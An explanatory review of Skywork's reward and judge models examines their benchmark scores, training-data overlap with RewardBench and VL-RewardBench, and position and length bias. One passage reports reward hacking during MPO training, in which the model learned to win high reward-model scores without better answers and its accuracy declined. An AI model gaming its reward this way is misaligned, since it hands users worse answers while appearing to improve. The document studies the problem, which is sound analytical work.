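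The published formula adds the two rewards without weights, so a low score from the reward model could outweigh the credit for a correct answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point from the rule. The rambling solution to the sector problem would then get 1 − 15.5 = −14.5, while a tidy wrong answer that the reward model scored at 0 would get 0, so training would favour the wrong answer. Skywork may well rescale the scores before adding them, but Chris and colleagues mention no such step. GRPO raised the MathVista score from 73.5% to 74.0% and the OlympiadBench score from 60.6% to 62.6%, so the combined reward did not obviously harm accuracy. The hallucination rate rose slightly, from 8.7% to 9.1%.

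For MPO, Chris and colleagues set a threshold for the preference data, apparently a minimum gap between the two scores. With a threshold of 10, accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, peaked at 73.6% after 750 training steps and fell to 68.9% by step 2,420. They link this drop to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without giving better answers.

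They recommend a higher threshold, because a run with a threshold of 15 reached 72.6% on MMMU, while one with a threshold of 7 reached 67.8%. But the first figure comes from step 420 and the second from step 2,420, so part of the difference may be due to stopping earlier. If the threshold is a score gap, raising it to 15 would still let through pairs that differ only in style, such as the sector answers, which are 21 points apart, and the Nigeria answers, which are 18 points apart.

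### Use by other groups

Researchers outside Skywork have mostly used the model as a baseline. *Learning What Matters* (2026) includes it among the baselines for a new vision-language reward model. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) lists it among image-and-text models that were not designed for video. *BaseReward* (2025) compares reward models by using them to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its main baseline in that comparison is another public model, R1-Reward, because R1-Reward had ranked higher in the paper's tests.

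Published training runs that use Skywork-VL Reward are hard to find outside Skywork. The model's official Hugging Face page has shown as few as 13 downloads in a month, but that count excludes copies on other sites, and companies rarely disclose which reward models they use. For now, almost all the evidence that it improves another model comes from Skywork's own work on R1V2.

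## Checking the benchmark scores

Skywork's main evidence for Skywork-Critic is its score on RewardBench. Skywork reports on the model card that in September 2024 the 70B model ranked first among generative models, and the 8B model ranked first among those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

RewardBench has about 3,000 preference pairs, and a judge that guesses gets about half of them right. The overall score is the plain average of four category scores.

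| Category | Llama 3.1 70B, before Skywork's training | 70B Critic | 8B Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2 | 96.6 | 93.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.2 | 87.9 | 81.4 |
| Safety | 82.8 | 93.1 | 91.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.0 | 95.5 | 89.8 |
| Overall | 84.0 | 93.3 | 89.0 |

Training didn't raise the score on ordinary chat, where Llama was already close to the maximum score. Almost half of the 70B model's gain came from Chat Hard, which includes many pairs where the worse answer reads well but doesn't do what the user asked. The 70B model led the second-placed model, a Salesforce judge, by only 0.6 points.

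### Test questions in the training data

The RewardBench team soon found that Skywork's training data overlapped with the benchmark. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert searched v0.1 of Skywork's 80K set for every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words in the RewardBench prompts. He found matches for 673 prompts, more than a fifth of the benchmark. Of these, 233 were in one mathematics subset and 297 in six coding subsets, so nearly four-fifths of the overlap was in the Reasoning category.

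Some matches are near-copies, such as a long prompt proposing a game of 20 Questions about the user's personality. Others may be trivial, because a single shared run of seven words counts as a match. For example, two unrelated coding exercises could both contain "return the sum of all even numbers". The method also misses paraphrases.

The main source of the overlap was Magpie Ultra, the part of the set that Llama 3.1 405B wrote. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the RewardBench prompts, and that Llama reproduced them when the Magpie method used it to generate user questions. This is plausible because RewardBench took some of its prompts from sources that borrow from popular training sets. If so, Skywork picked up the overlap by accident.

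Lambert compared only the prompts. The Magpie pairs have their own answers and labels, so a model trained on them was exposed to some of the test questions but not to RewardBench's answer key. That makes the leak less serious, though training on the questions could still raise a model's score.

Skywork responded with v0.2 of the dataset. By Liu and colleagues' count, the number of overlapping training prompts fell from 5,402 to 445. The number of RewardBench prompts with a match in the dataset fell much less, with 460 still matched in v0.2. Liu and colleagues consider these scattered matches probably harmless.

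They then retrained their reward models on v0.2. The 8B model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1, and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. If overlapping questions had inflated the original scores, the Reasoning score should have fallen most, but it rose for both models. Removing every remaining match gave almost the same results. This is good evidence that the overlap did not inflate the scores.

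It is only indirect evidence for Skywork-Critic. On the Critic's card, Skywork names v0.1 as a source but also says it checked that the training data contained no RewardBench test information. Both statements can be true only if Skywork checked for something narrower than shared prompts, such as copied test pairs. Skywork doesn't appear to have released a retrained version, and the card doesn't mention one. Lambert added a leaderboard flag for models known to have trained on the dataset. The Critic fits that description, but Lambert's note doesn't list the flagged models.

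A developer can also overfit to a benchmark when the training data contains none of its questions, by repeatedly choosing the data that gives the best score. Liu and colleagues raised the 8B reward model's score to 95.5 through further data selection, but did not release that version, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gain was real or came from overfitting. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) argues that the v0.1 episode at least shows that Skywork knows how to select public data that does well on a popular benchmark. The best check is therefore a test that Skywork was not looking at when it chose its data.

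### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a harder test, *JudgeBench*, in which one answer is correct and the other wrong. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 pairs combines a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. Since one model wrote both, the judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

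Tan and colleagues run each pair in both orders and count a flipped verdict as wrong. This makes the scores look low. A judge that guesses at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picks the first answer would score 0%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so its verdict can't flip, and guessing would give it 50%.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
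|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 33.3 | 40.9 |
| 8B Critic | 51.3 | 54.1 | 73.2 | 33.3 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.3 | 49.0 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| 70B Critic | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| Skywork's 8B reward model | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |

Both Critics beat the Llama models they are based on and were the best of the specially trained judges in the test. Their largest gains were in maths, the most common subject in their Magpie training data. On coding, the 8B Critic did no better than its Llama model, and the 70B Critic got two fewer of the 42 pairs right than its Llama model did.

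The comparison with Llama doesn't isolate the effect of Skywork's training, because the prompts differed. Tan and colleagues had Llama write its own solution and analyse both answers before deciding, while Skywork prompts its Critics to reply with only a letter. The Critics therefore outscored Llama with much less computation, but might have done even better if they had been allowed to reason first.

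Skywork's 8B reward model also beat both Critics, including the one almost nine times its size. The scoring rule may explain much of the reward model's lead over the 8B Critic. In Salesforce's tests, that Critic changed its verdict on about 14% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. If it did the same on JudgeBench and each flipped pair earned half credit, its score would rise by about 7 points to roughly 60%. Flipped pairs do less harm than the JudgeBench score suggests if a developer can discard them.

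JudgeBench scores depend partly on formatting. The benchmark's knowledge questions include an instruction to repeat the letter of the final answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Removing the instruction and the repeated letters should not change which answer is correct, but when Zhilin Wang did this, the original 8B reward model's score on these questions fell from 58.5% to 53.0%, and the strongest Skywork-Reward-V2 model's score fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. Wang did not test Skywork-Critic.

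### Salesforce's comparison

The Salesforce figures come from *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which compares Salesforce's own SFR-Judge models with other judges on seven pairwise benchmarks. It reports averages of 77.5 for the 8B Critic, 80.0 for the 70B Critic and 84.3 for the 70B SFR-Judge.

The 70B Critic's average appears to be wrong. Its seven listed scores are 93.3, 83.7, 57.3, 90.3, 69.6, 92.5 and 86.6, which average 81.9. Unless one of those scores is a misprint, the gap to Salesforce's best judge is 2.4 points instead of 4.2. The corrected average also reverses the paper's conclusion that Salesforce's 8B judge, at 80.9, beats the 70B Critic on average.

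The 70B Critic did better than Salesforce's 70B judge on three of the seven benchmarks: RewardBench, a summarisation test and a test of common judging biases. It did worse on harmlessness, long answers, fine-grained criteria and a benchmark that allows ties. Ties are an obvious problem for the Critic because its training prompt had no option for them. On the fine-grained test, Salesforce's judge had the advantage of being trained on similar data.

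These scores are also slightly inflated for every judge. On all the benchmarks except RewardBench, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran both orders and reported the better run. A user who runs only one order can't know in advance which will be better.

### Position and length bias

Wang, Xu and colleagues separately measured position bias as the share of pairs on which a judge picks the same answer in both orders. The 8B Critic averaged 85.8% and the 70B Critic 89.2% over the six benchmarks other than RewardBench. Salesforce's 70B judge was the most consistent at 91.4%, and GPT-4o scored 79.6%. Both Critics do well by comparison, but a developer who labels 10,000 pairs with the 70B model can still expect its choice to change on around 1,100 of them when the answers are swapped.

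The Critics also look resistant to length bias, the tendency to prefer a longer answer regardless of quality. On EvalBiasBench, a set of trick pairs, the 8B model got every length question right and the 70B model got 94%. But the percentages imply that there were only 17 length questions, so the 70B model missed just one. The test is also similar to Skywork's training data. The same researchers made EvalBiasBench and the OffsetBias training set, and Wang, Xu and colleagues note that Skywork's method for making bad answers closely resembles the one used to make the test pairs.

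A larger test supports the result. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) gave the 70B Critic and three general-purpose models 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions from the SciArena dataset. They estimated how much each feature of an answer affected its chance of being chosen, holding the other features constant. The Critic had a negligible preference for longer answers, while Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured them.

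The same test also found that the Critic was biased against answers with more citations. When an answer's lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 12.8 percentage points with the Critic and 3.5 points with human experts. The Critic could not open the cited papers, so it wasn't penalising citations that failed to support the text. It showed no clear bias against citations on a second dataset of 169 pairs, so the effect may be specific to SciArena. The bias is worth checking for when using the Critic to compare research assistants.

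A judge that ignores length can also fail to match human experts' preferences. In that second dataset, the experts favoured longer answers, perhaps because those answers were more complete.

### How judges compare in 2026

Skywork-Critic's results date from 2024 and 2025, and general-purpose models have since become much better judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of these models in March and April 2026 for *Reliability without Validity*, but did not test Skywork-Critic. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer in 96.4% of JudgeBench pairs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 95.6%.

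These figures don't use JudgeBench's strict two-order rule, so they can't be compared directly with the 70B Critic's 57.4%. GPT-4o has scores from both tests, which allows a rough comparison. It scored 56.6% in the original JudgeBench test, almost the same as the Critic, and 66.7% in the 2026 study, where it ranked eighteenth of 21. The Critic would probably rank near the bottom too, although GPT-4o is at a disadvantage on this benchmark because the pairs come from questions it found difficult.

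On RewardBench, by contrast, the Critic's 93.3 would rank around ninth in the same group. Judges' ranks often vary this way between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge that is good at predicting which answer people will like can still be poor at finding the correct one.

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

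κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from guessing. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If the two verdicts are equally common, p_e is 0.5, so the Critic's 93.3% on RewardBench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.87, Llama's 84.0% to 0.68, and an accuracy of 61% to 0.22.

Length bias was tiny in all 21 judges, so the Critic's resistance to it no longer sets it apart. Some judges still show position bias. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, even though it gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated a test.

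### Skywork-VL Reward on VL-RewardBench

The main benchmark for Skywork-VL Reward is VL-RewardBench. Wang and colleagues report that it had the highest overall score of the models they compared, ahead of commercial models such as GPT-4o. The table also includes the Qwen model it was built from and IXC-2.5-Reward, another open reward model of the same size.

| Category | Pairs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | IXC-2.5-Reward | Skywork-VL Reward |
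|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 183 | 43.4 | 80.3 | 66.0 |
| Hallucination | 749 | 42.0 | 65.3 | 80.0 |
| Reasoning | 318 | 63.0 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Overall accuracy | 1,250 | 48.0 | 66.3 | 73.1 |
| Macro average | | 49.5 | 68.6 | 69.0 |

Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, so the hallucination category makes up 60% of it. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) recommends the macro average, which gives each category equal weight, because the categories are uneven in size. On that measure, Skywork's lead over IXC-2.5-Reward shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.4, which is too small to be meaningful.

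About nine-tenths of Skywork's overall gain over Qwen comes from the hallucination pairs. Most of these test whether the judge notices a claim about something that isn't in the picture, such as a towel in a bathroom that has none. This skill is useful, but the way Li, Wei and colleagues chose the pairs exaggerates the improvement. They ran four small vision-language models on a large pool of general and hallucination pairs and kept only those that all four misjudged. People then removed pairs with wrong or unclear labels.

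One of the four was Qwen2-VL-7B, the predecessor of Skywork's base model. It scores 19.1% on hallucination, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the pairs were selected for its mistakes. Skywork's base model probably makes some of the same mistakes, which would help explain why it also scores below 50%. A score of 80% is still well above chance, but the 38-point rise starts from an artificially low baseline.

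A more serious problem is that some test pairs may also have been in the training data. Li, Wei and colleagues drew the hallucination pairs from three public datasets, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, using all of their samples as candidates, and Skywork trained its model on RLAIF-V. Unlike the RewardBench overlap, this one could include the answers and labels as well as the questions.

How much this matters depends on how many of the 749 pairs came from RLAIF-V, and Li, Wei and colleagues don't give that number when they describe their sources. Wang and colleagues describe removing duplicates within their training data, but they don't mention checking it against VL-RewardBench. Someone with both datasets could settle the question by matching images and prompts, then scoring the model only on pairs it had not seen. Until then, the 80.0 is best treated as an upper estimate. On the other two categories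 alone, Skywork-VL Reward averages 63.5 and IXC-2.5-Reward about 70.

The reasoning result is also disappointing, because Skywork collected about 50,000 human comparisons specifically to improve the judging of reasoning, yet the score went from 63.0 to 61.0. The drop amounts to about six pairs and could easily be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. Li, Wei and colleagues matched the two answers in each reasoning pair to within about 10% in length and mostly separated them by correctness, so a model that had learned to prefer tidy reasoning over rambling would gain little. This fits the earlier doubt about whether Skywork-VL Reward recognises sound reasoning or only clean presentation.

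On the text-only RewardBench, Skywork-VL Reward scores 90.1, compared with 82.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 93.1 for Skywork's own text-only 8B model. Most of the gain over Qwen comes from Chat Hard, where the score rises from 63.8 to 87.5. Safety rises by 7.0 points and reasoning by 5.6, while ordinary chat falls from 94.3 to 90.0. The text pairs in its training data came from v0.2, so they include the remaining overlap with RewardBench, though the retraining results suggest the effect is small.

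BaseReward, a later reward model, starts from the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B model as Skywork-VL Reward but trains on 2.8 million preference pairs, about 15 times as many. It keeps the plain Bradley-Terry loss and replaces the single scoring layer with two. Skywork-VL Reward ranked first in May 2025 against the models available that spring, so a developer choosing a reward model now should also test newer ones such as BaseReward.
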